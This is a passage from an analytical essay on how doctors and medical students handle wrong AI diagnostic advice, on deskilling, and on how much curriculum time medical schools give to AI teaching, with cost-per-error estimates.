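The most experienced doctors' accuracy fell by 20 points, the largest fall of any group, yet Hedman and colleagues write that the wrong suggestions did not mislead them. The claim seems to rest on a ratio that the researchers call automation bias, which is the number of times people gave up a right answer after wrong advice divided by the number of times they kept it. For all participants it was 174 ÷ 148, or about 1.2. The researchers treat anything above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, and the most experienced doctors had a ratio of 0.9. But a ratio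 of 0.9 means that these doctors gave up nine right answers for every ten they kept, or 47% of their right answers. The students' ratio of 1.4 means that they gave up 58%, which is 11 percentage points more than the doctors with over a decade of practice.

The experienced doctors' larger advantage was that their first answers were right more often. The three images were hard, and the students' 35% is about what they would have scored by guessing among three diagnoses. Someone who has guessed has no reason to stick with her answer when a tool disagrees. A tool that made its mistakes on easier images would probably mislead fewer people.

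Specialised training gave much stronger protection in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents assessed 15 written breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half the estimates were deliberately wrong. Ten residents were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth and had all completed a rotation in breast radiology. When the estimates were wrong, the share of correct recommendations for managing the patient fell from 77.3% to 45.3% among the junior residents, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among the senior residents. When the case described a cancer and the AI put the risk too low, the juniors were right 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was accurate.

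The errors were probably easier to spot than those in the eardrum study. The wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents read descriptions of the images instead of having to find anything on a scan. A senior resident can see that a low risk score doesn't match a textbook description of a cancer. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues still doubt that training level alone is a sufficient safeguard, and their caution is justified because each group had only ten residents.

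Primary care doctors also coped well with wrong AI advice about skin conditions. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 153 of them and 623 members of the public. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, an LLM's explanations improved the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. But doctors who saw the AI's answer before forming their own were noticeably more likely to go along with it. Everett and colleagues found no such disadvantage in showing the AI's answer first, but their trial had no planted errors, so deferring to the AI was less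 risky.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology experts who estimated what share of the cells in an image were tumour cells. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led an expert to reverse a correct judgement. More experienced and more self-assured experts relied less on the AI, but on average its estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and neither medical nor AI training would give pathologists more time.

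Experience doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between student and qualified radiographers, though it grouped newly qualified radiographers with experienced ones.

Opponents of AI lessons can fairly cite most of these results, but the results don't show that a few hours of AI teaching would do harm. A doctor who works 1,800 hours a year builds up nearly 20,000 hours in 11 years, and taking four hours from a lecture course barely changes that. Cutting a whole breast-imaging rotation would be a much larger loss. None of these studies compared people who had been taught about AI with people who hadn't, so a course might add to the protection that experience gives. It could matter most for junior doctors, who will be on duty long before they have 11 years of experience.

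### Right answers that doctors gave up

A doctor can know enough to reach the right diagnosis and still abandon it after seeing an AI tool's answer. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* all worked in dermatology, and 20 of them had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 written questions alone, then saw the answers from an LLM system called CORA, along with passages from the guidelines and textbook it used. The physicians could then change their own answers.

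Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones, 17 of them after wrong advice from CORA.

Before making a final choice, the physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer. When they thought at least one did, they followed CORA far more often, whether it was right or wrong. They resisted only 35% of its wrong advice in those cases, compared with 92% when they thought no passage supported the answer.

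The figures for wrong advice are based on 23 decisions with apparent support and 25 without. The researchers also didn't vary the citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who was already starting to agree with CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously.

Trusting the citations was reasonable most of the time. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. In an invented example, a question asks which treatment for a rash is safe in pregnancy, and the tool cites a guideline that recommends its chosen drug for that rash but doesn't mention pregnancy. A doctor needs medical knowledge to see that the pregnancy determines which treatment is right. It also helps to know that LLMs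 can cite real sources for claims the sources don't support.

Telling doctors to open the references probably isn't enough. These physicians saw every cited passage with the relevant sentences highlighted, and had to rate each passage before continuing. They still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a passage seemed to support the wrong one.

### Convincing explanations and students

Students at the start of their training have less knowledge to test an explanation against. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students who hadn't started clinical placements to answer 25 exam questions with no explanations, correct AI explanations, or plausible but misleading ones. Students given misleading explanations were less accurate than those given none. Correct explanations didn't significantly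 improve accuracy, but the trial could have missed a modest improvement because each group had only about 37 students, assuming the groups were equal.

The misleading explanations may also have made students less likely to ask for help. The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that students were more confident with LLM assistance, and that those given misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. Students who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it with a senior doctor. Something similar may happen later in training. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that when radiology residents reviewed mammograms again with AI, they changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2%.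 The study had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from looking twice.

Orson Xu, who led the dermatology study, thinks that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence. His account fits Teng and colleagues' students, and it suggests teaching a disease before letting students consult an LLM about it. The trial varied the explanations but not the teaching, so it doesn't show whether a lesson on how LLMs produce convincing falsehoods would have protected the students.

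Explanations can also fail to help qualified clinicians. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

### Losing a skill, or never learning it

A doctor who relies on a tool may gradually lose the knowledge she needs to supervise it, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence for this is a 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy clinics by Budzyń and colleagues. It measured how often doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of colonoscopies after the doctors began to use AI routinely. If that is accurate, doctors working without AI found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

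Sánchez considers the study weak evidence because it compares the same service before and after it adopted AI. The patients may have been healthier in the later period, or the doctors busier, and the study had no comparison group without AI to check for such changes. He concludes that it can't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts. But a fall of a fifth is large enough to justify a better study, and hospitals could run one by having randomly chosen doctors work without the software for a few months.

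Even if the loss of skill is real, patients could be better off while the software is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI assistance raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss of skill would hurt patients when the software was down or the doctor moved to a hospital without it.

A decline in a doctor's own ability to spot growths would weaken supervision in a way that is hard to see. Suppose the software marks 85 of 100 growths and the doctor finds nine of the 15 it misses, for a total of 94. If her skill declines and she finds only six of the 15, the total drops to 91. That may still be far more than she ever found alone, so nobody worries, even though she now misses three more of the growths that the software missed.

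A clinician needs practice to maintain her own detection skills, and a lecture on deskilling won't provide it. The hospital could switch the AI software off for some procedures, which would also show whether her unaided detection was getting worse. But the patients in those procedures would lose the benefit of the software, and the hospital would have to justify that to them.

Students risk never acquiring the skill. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, call this never-skilling and distinguish it from mis-skilling, in which a student learns something wrong and mistakes it for competence. They mention a second-year resident who struggled to explain the reasoning in a flawless note that an AI had written. They also cite a study of 157 first-year medical students who worked with virtual patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. Students like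 these are poorly placed to decide which tasks they can safely give to an AI, since they may hand over judgements they couldn't check.

The editorial in *npj Digital Medicine* compares these worries to the 1960s fear that calculators would ruin children's arithmetic. Schools protected the core skills and put more emphasis on reasoning. The editorial also notes the concern that the comparison may not be reassuring, because AI now takes on judgement and interpretation, which are much more central to a doctor's job than long division is to a mathematician's.

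### When the tool is better than the supervisor

As a tool becomes more accurate, doctors can rely less on knowing more than it does. The published counts for the 46 dermatology physicians illustrate this. Their 736 decisions fall into four groups, according to whether the physician's answer before seeing CORA's was right and whether CORA's was right.

| Right at first | Decisions | What the physicians did |
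|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | Changed to a wrong answer in 6 |
| Only CORA | 171 | Adopted CORA's answer in 110, refused it in 61 |
| Only the physician | 48 | Kept the right answer in 31, gave it up in 17 |
| Neither | 44 | Stayed wrong in all 44 |

CORA was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%, while the physicians were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by copying its every answer. They caught 31 of CORA's errors, but they rejected 61 correct suggestions and changed six correct answers on which they and CORA had agreed to wrong ones. If they had always known whether to trust themselves or CORA, they would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94%. Supervision could therefore have raised accuracy more than six points above CORA's own, but instead left it nearly five points below.

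When only the physician or only CORA was right, it was CORA 78% of the time. A physician who knew that would have good reason to defer to CORA more often, but she could learn it only from a test of the tool. She can use her medical knowledge to recognize that she disagrees with CORA, but she needs the tool's record to judge how much weight to give her own opinion. A single figure for the whole tool would be a crude guide, because if she always deferred, she would catch none of CORA's errors. She also needs to know which kinds of question it gets wrong.

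The balance shifts as the models improve. In this experiment, CORA used Llama-4 Scout, an openly available model. With GPT-5 instead, it answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly, which would leave physicians about half as many errors to catch.

However, these were written multiple-choice questions, and the researchers used only those for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. Each question also contained the facts needed to answer it. A patient in a clinic may forget to mention a drug, or have a rash that looks different from the description in the notes. A doctor who would score lower than the tool on a written exam can still examine the patient and find out something the tool didn't have. She needs medical knowledge to realise that the fact matters, and some knowledge of the tool to realise that the fact was missing from its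 input. For example, a doctor who knows about the missing blood count in Epic's sepsis score can go and look at the patient.

A doctor who often makes mistakes can still benefit from a tool that also makes some. In a children's emergency department, AI corrected inexperienced residents' diagnoses for 4.1% of patients and turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one for 1.5%, according to *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*. The residents caught only some of the tool's errors, but there was still a net gain of 2.6 correct diagnoses per 100 patients.

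For some narrow tasks, no specialist checks each result. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images at the point of care. In a trial of 900 people, it found 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Supervising such a system mostly means testing it beforehand and measuring its errors afterwards. The clinician in the room needs to notice symptoms that the software isn't designed to detect, but she doesn't need to read a retina better than the software does.

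## How many hours AI teaching takes and where schools find them

Most US medical schools say they teach something about AI, but the main survey of them gives no figure for hours. The AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025) reports that 140 of the 182 schools that answered, or 77%, had AI in the curriculum, up from 53% the previous year. The survey went out in 2024 and asked mainly about the 2023–24 academic year, so the 77% is more than two years old. Only three Canadian schools answered, so both percentages essentially describe the United States.

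A school can accurately report that it covers AI even if it gives only one lecture on it. Of the 140 schools that taught AI, 107 (59% of all schools that answered) did so in required courses, and 33 offered it only as an elective. Required lessons most often covered basic concepts (60 schools) or ethics, law and social effects (57). Only 41 schools said their required teaching covered AI in the delivery of care, the topic closest to supervision.

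The barriers the AAMC describes are a lack of policies and equipment, not a lack of time. Ninety-four schools had no policy on appropriate use of AI, and only 30% gave students secure access to an AI tool for learning. Students without that access can practise finding an LLM's mistakes only on their own accounts, where they shouldn't enter a real patient's details.

The share of schools teaching AI has probably risen since then, but the AAMC was still using its 2023–24 curriculum data in a July 2026 report on another subject. The AAMC's *Generative AI in Academic Medicine* (2025) reports that 78% of schools offer training in generative AI, but that figure includes workshops and introductory sessions for staff as well as students, so it doesn't show what is in the medical course.

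*Novel Blended Learning on Artificial Intelligence for Medical Students*, by Oftring, Deutsch and colleagues, cites a study in which 72% of the German medical schools surveyed said they offered some teaching on AI. In a survey of students at about the same time, 70% said they had never had any teaching on digital topics. Both can be true because most of the AI teaching was elective or extracurricular, so many students could have missed it. Only two schools had a separate AI subject in the core curriculum.

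*AI Integration in Spanish Undergraduate Medical Education* (Enériz Janeiro, Pitombeira Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published course guides of all 52 Spanish universities that offer a medical degree. In 2025–26, ten had a course specifically on AI, six mentioned AI in a broader course, and 36 had neither. The review could easily have missed lectures that the guides don't mention, so Spain may be less far behind the United States than these figures suggest.

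Most of the Spanish courses are worth three of the degree's 360 credits. Enériz Janeiro and colleagues put the average at 1.17% of the degree, although the credits they list for the 11 specific AI courses average 0.9%. A European credit represents 25 to 30 hours of a student's work, including private study, so a three-credit course takes 75 to 90 hours. That is a lot of time, but nearly all the courses are electives, and few students choose them. According to the study's summary, only Jaén's course is compulsory, but the study also lists a core course at Córdoba that combines AI with documentation and the history of medicine.

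Enériz Janeiro and colleagues think progress has been slow partly because Spain's accreditation standards have no explicit AI requirement. In the United States, the AAMC's *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* now offers schools a national framework for the skills doctors need at each stage of training. The framework can help schools agree on what to teach, but those that adopt it still have to find hours in the curriculum.

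### What students gained from short courses

*Promoting AI Competencies for Medical Students* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2024) found 11 published accounts of real AI courses for medical students. Eight of the courses were electives, two were extracurricular and only one was mandatory. The shortest took 16 hours and the longest a year.

Two of the 11 were at Emory University in Atlanta and Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The Emory course, described in Abid, Murugan and colleagues' *AI Education for Fourth-Year Medical Students*, is a month-long, mostly self-guided online elective. The Dartmouth course, described in Park, Pinto-Powell and colleagues' *Preparing healthcare leaders of the digital age* (2024), ran alongside the first-year courses on immunology, blood, the heart and the lungs. While studying the lungs, for example, students also discussed a paper on using a neural network to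 predict mutations in lung cancer.

Harvard's month-long introduction to AI, sometimes mentioned as a model, is for only some of its medical students. Leddy's *"A new scientific discipline" emerges* describes it as a requirement for first-year medical students in Health Sciences and Technology, a programme Harvard runs with MIT. They attend lectures and analyse research papers in August, then return in January to work on a project with a computer science graduate student.

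| Course | Time | Learners | Content | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI module in a five-day German elective, Oftring and colleagues | 20 hours, including preparation and project work | 35 volunteers in their clinical years | Workshops on a diagnostic chatbot, radiology and pathology, then discussion | Opinions, in group interviews | All 35 would recommend the elective |
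| Emory elective, Abid and colleagues | One month | 19 volunteers in their fourth year | Online courses, then projects in each student's future specialty | Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | Average rose from 2.5 to 4.1 |
| Harvard-MIT course, Leddy | Sessions in August and January | First-year medical students in one programme | Foundations of AI, critical reading, a project | None reported | None reported |
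| Dartmouth elective, Park and colleagues | Short sessions over seven months | 10 volunteers in their first year | Journal clubs, coding demonstrations, talks by researchers | Self-rated confidence, and satisfaction | Confidence rose in all four subjects, and satisfaction averaged 4.29 out of 5 |
| US elective by Krive and colleagues, reviewed by Ma and colleagues | Four weeks | 20 volunteers | AI terms, appraisal of research, ethics, team projects | Knowledge, by quiz | Average score rose from 68% to 97% |

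The table includes four evaluations, since the Harvard-MIT course has no reported results. Three recorded only what students thought of the course or of themselves. Krive and colleagues' quiz is the only objective knowledge test that Ma and colleagues found in the 11 courses they reviewed. Another of the 11, in Germany, may also have used one, since its students' marks rose from 4 to 8.3 out of 10. None of the results in the table shows whether a student would reject a wrong diagnosis from an AI tool.

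The Emory results show that self-ratings can reveal little about what students have learned. Students' average rating of their technical skills fell from 2.6 to 1.9, while their rating of their understanding of AI rose. They presumably hadn't lost any skills in a month. Abid and colleagues suggest that students had been overconfident and then realized how complex the work was. If so, the lower rating was a sign of learning, and a higher one could have meant that they were still overconfident. The fall may also have been due to chance, since only 15 students answered beforehand and 12 afterwards. Abid and colleagues call self-reported confidence a flawed measure.

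Oftring and colleagues conclude that their module "effectively generates competences", but they held interviews only after the course, which can't establish this. One of the module's exercises is still worth copying. A lecturer plays a patient, and one student takes the history and proposes a diagnosis. A second student then reads out the questions from a diagnostic chatbot, and the class compares the two sets of questions and diagnoses. Students see what they and the chatbot each missed. The exercise could also test how well students judge the chatbot's advice if the chatbot were sometimes wrong and each student's first answer were recorded.

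These courses would be hard to give to everyone. Emory admits at most three students a month, so a class of 150 would need more than four years. The German elective taught 35 students in three runs, about 12 at a time. A school with 300 students in a year would have to run it 25 times, with radiologists, pathologists and computer scientists present each time. Volunteers also make any course look better. Dartmouth asked applicants for an essay on their interest in the subject, and seven of the 10 students already knew how to program. Even so, attendance was uneven, and Park and colleagues suspect that students prioritized subjects in the licensing exam.

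### Replacing facts that students memorise

A school that wants to add AI teaching without lengthening the week must cut something else. In an October 2026 JAMA article, Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter propose cutting encyclopaedic memorisation, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη και Ιατρική Εκπαίδευση* (2026) in the Greek newspaper To Pontiki. Students would still learn the foundations of physiology, disease and drug treatment, and anything a doctor must know immediately in an emergency. They would look up the rest using technology.

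Existing teachers could make these cuts, but they would first have to agree on which facts a doctor can safely look up. The time saved wouldn't necessarily go to AI lessons, because Burk-Rafel and Wachter also want students to become better at examining patients and at turning a diagnosis into a treatment plan that suits the patient. The AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* reports that Wachter and two other speakers at the AAMC's annual meeting in November urged schools to focus on doctors' human skills. A school that followed this advice might spend most of the saved hours on bedside teaching.

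That could still help with supervision, because a doctor who examines patients well can find things that aren't in any tool's data. Burk-Rafel and Wachter also recommend practice with and without AI, and simulated cases containing deliberate errors. A teacher can add an error to a case that students were already going to discuss, which takes much less time than a new course.

### Using courses that already exist

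The AAMC reports that the medical school in San Antonio includes a 90-minute presentation on generative AI in a course on medicine, behaviour and society that focuses on ethics, and that the University of Virginia has students use AI in its standard clinical-reasoning exercises. At King Juan Carlos University in Madrid, a compulsory first-year course on medical information includes AI tools for finding and reading research.

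How much material a course must drop to make room for AI, and how much help its teacher needs, depend on the course. A statistics course that swaps in a sepsis alert as an example drops almost nothing, and its teacher needs only a short briefing on the tool. In an ethics course, 90 minutes on AI replaces 90 minutes on another topic, perhaps consent or care of the dying, unless AI serves as the example in an already planned discussion of consent. The ethicist can lead that discussion but may need help with the technical facts.

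Radiology teaching probably offers the most useful practice per hour. For example, students could read 10 chest X-rays in a session and write down their answers. The radiologist would then show them an AI tool's reading of each image, including two wrong readings, and give them two minutes per image to decide whether to change their answer. This would add 20 minutes, so the class might get through eight images instead of 10. The teacher could also count how often students accepted bad advice and refused good advice. She needs to know the images well and to have used such a tool, but she doesn't need to know how to build one.

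In *Why MIT needs to gradually and responsibly train its future doctors*, published in The Tech, Archana Podury, a graduate of the Harvard-MIT programme, gives another reason to use existing courses. Students who feel they must catch up on AI by themselves don't know how much is enough. If AI had a defined place beside statistics and ethics, they would know what the school expects. She also warns that the new material adds to an already heavy load.

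A separate AI course needs a few teachers who know the subject well, whereas adding AI to 10 existing courses requires at least 10 teachers who know enough not to mislead students. In a 2025 survey of 715 teachers by the American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine, more than six in 10 already used AI at least weekly, and 48.5% intended to incorporate it into their teaching within a year (*Strategic Overview & Phases of AI in OME*). But incorporating AI into teaching can mean using a chatbot to write exam questions, which doesn't teach students about AI. Pylman (2025) offers medical educators a tool for assessing their own AI skills, which can show them what they need to learn, but they still need time to learn it.

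Morales-Cevallos, Vique López and colleagues (2026), in *Development of AI competencies within the medical curriculum*, reviewed 20 studies and concluded that integrated teaching spread over several years provides the strongest foundation. They say their review maps the field and does not assess whether particular courses work. Integrated teaching was the most common approach in those studies, which shows what educators favour but is weak evidence that students learn more from it.

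### Placements, specialist training and continuing education

On a placement, students meet tools that a hospital uses. If a consultant spends five minutes a week discussing one AI output during a 40-week year on the wards, each student gets three hours and 20 minutes of teaching without a change to the timetable. The time comes from discussion of other patients or from the consultant's next task. What students see also depends on luck, because one may spend a month with an image reader while another sees no AI tool. The teacher is whoever runs the ward, who may know less about LLMs than the student.

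Moving the teaching to specialist training would make it more relevant, because a future radiologist could learn about image readers, and a future emergency doctor about sepsis scores, just before they start to rely on them. The hours would come from residents' protected teaching or from their work with patients, and hospitals would have to find specialists able to teach. However, residents who had used chatbots without guidance during four years of medical school would arrive with habits from that time.

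Continuing education can reach doctors who graduated long before AI teaching began. A 20-hour course, the length of the one the Lahore doctors took, would earn a German doctor about 27 of the 250 points she needs every five years. It would replace other continuing education, such as updates on new drugs, though she would lose little if the course it replaced wasn't useful. Online courses are easy to find. Harvard Medical School's *AI in Medicine*, for example, takes three to four hours and costs $495. But doctors mostly choose their own topics, so those who trust AI tools too readily may never pick a course on how the tools fail.

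A hospital can also require its staff to attend a session when it installs a tool, and again after an important update. Leading these sessions would leave informatics specialists less time for monitoring.

### What happened with evidence-based medicine

Medical schools had a similar argument in the 1990s about evidence-based medicine, which teaches doctors to find research, judge its quality and use it in decisions about patients. Like supervising an AI tool, it requires a doctor to decide how far to trust a claim she didn't produce and whether it applies to her patient. Teachers also had to find room for evidence-based medicine in a full curriculum.

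A 2004 BMJ review by Arri Coomarasamy and Khalid Khan compared ways of teaching evidence-based medicine to doctors after medical school. Stand-alone courses improved only doctors' knowledge, while teaching integrated into clinical work also improved their skills, attitudes and behaviour. This is the best available reason to expect AI lessons to work better on the wards than in a lecture hall.

There is little evidence for this, though. Of the 23 studies in the review, only five looked at clinically integrated teaching, and only two of those were randomised trials. Most of the studies were unrelated, so the difference between the two kinds of course could partly reflect different doctors, teachers or tests. Courses on the wards may also have been longer.

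Later reviews are inconclusive. Dragan Ilic and Stephen Maloney examined nine randomised trials in 2014 and found that learners became more competent whichever method their teachers used, and that no method was clearly better. But the trials mostly compared formats such as lectures and online courses, so they provide little evidence about the effect of integrating teaching with patient care. In an overview of earlier reviews, also from 2014, Taryn Young and colleagues favoured clinically integrated teaching that combines several methods and includes assessment. Together these results make integration on the wards a sensible first choice, but they are no reason to cancel a good stand-alone course before its replacement is ready.

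The word "integrated" causes some confusion. Coomarasamy and Khan used it to mean teaching that was part of caring for patients. An hour on AI in a statistics course is integrated into the curriculum, but it is still classroom teaching. So was the Dartmouth elective, which matched its papers to the organs students were studying but taught people who had no patients. Educators who cite evidence-based medicine to support either format are applying the result too broadly. It applies much better to a resident who checks an AI tool's advice on her own patient and then discusses it with a senior doctor.

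Teaching AI also differs from teaching evidence-based medicine. A doctor who practises evidence-based medicine usually starts with a question and looks for an answer, but AI advice often appears before she has asked for it, so she may need to learn when to stop and think more than how to search. The methods for judging a randomised trial have also changed little since 2004, whereas a resident who learns on the wards how one AI tool fails will have to learn again when the hospital replaces it.

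### Hours of teaching per error caught

No trial has measured how many more errors doctors catch after an AI course, so the value of the hours has to be estimated from assumptions. If a doctor makes 2,000 decisions a year with AI advice, about nine per working day, and the advice is wrong 5% of the time, she receives wrong advice 100 times a year. A course that raises the share she catches by 10 percentage points, for example from 50% to 60%, would help her catch 10 more errors a year. A 20-hour course would then require two hours of training for each extra error caught in the first year.

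Two hours is time well spent if some of those errors would have seriously harmed a patient, but not if most were trivial or if a pharmacist or colleague would have noticed them anyway. Whether the time is well spent also depends heavily on how long the gain lasts and when the doctor takes the course. The table covers five years of her practice, starting right after the course in every row except the fourth.

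| Assumption | Extra errors caught in five years | Teaching time per extra error |
|---|---|---|
| The gain lasts | 50 | 24 minutes |
| The gain halves every year | 19.4 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| The gain would halve, but an hour's refresher each later year restores it | 50 | 29 minutes |
| The gain halves every year, and she took the course four years before starting work | 1.2 | 16 hours 31 minutes |
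| The gain lasts, but only 1% of the advice is wrong | 10 | 2 hours |
| The course has no effect | 0 | No amount of time is enough |

In the fourth row, a first-year student learns to question AI advice, but the skill fades over the four years before she has patients of her own. The rate of fading is invented, and practice during placements could slow it. But if the gain fades at anything like this rate, the same 20 hours would be far more useful at the start of residency, or as short sessions repeated through the course. Refreshers take the least teaching time per extra error caught of any option in the table. They add four hours in total, and clinicians catch more than 30 extra errors, which works out to about eight minutes of teaching per error.

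A shorter course could also take much less time per error. If the first four hours produced half of the 10-point gain, they would take 48 minutes per error in the first year, and the other 16 hours would take more than three hours per error. Nobody knows whether the first hours of an AI course produce most of the benefit, but it is plausible because a student can quickly learn that an LLM invents references or that a missing blood count stops an alert from firing.

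These figures hold only if students would otherwise have learned nothing in those 20 hours. Suppose that 20 more hours of clinical teaching would have raised the share of errors caught by six points, because students would recognise more wrong diagnoses. Choosing AI lessons instead would add only four points, or four more errors caught a year, and the teaching time per extra error caught in the first year would rise from two hours to five. If the clinical teaching would have added more than 10 points, replacing it with AI lessons would make supervision worse.

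They also leave out the 1,900 pieces of advice that are right. If the course makes the doctor warier and she rejects an extra 1% of these, she turns down 19 good suggestions a year while catching 10 bad ones. Rejecting good advice does no harm when her own answer is just as good. If that is true in 70% of cases, she can reject an extra 33 or so good suggestions a year, or 1.75% of the 1,900, before the harm cancels the benefit of catching the 10 errors.
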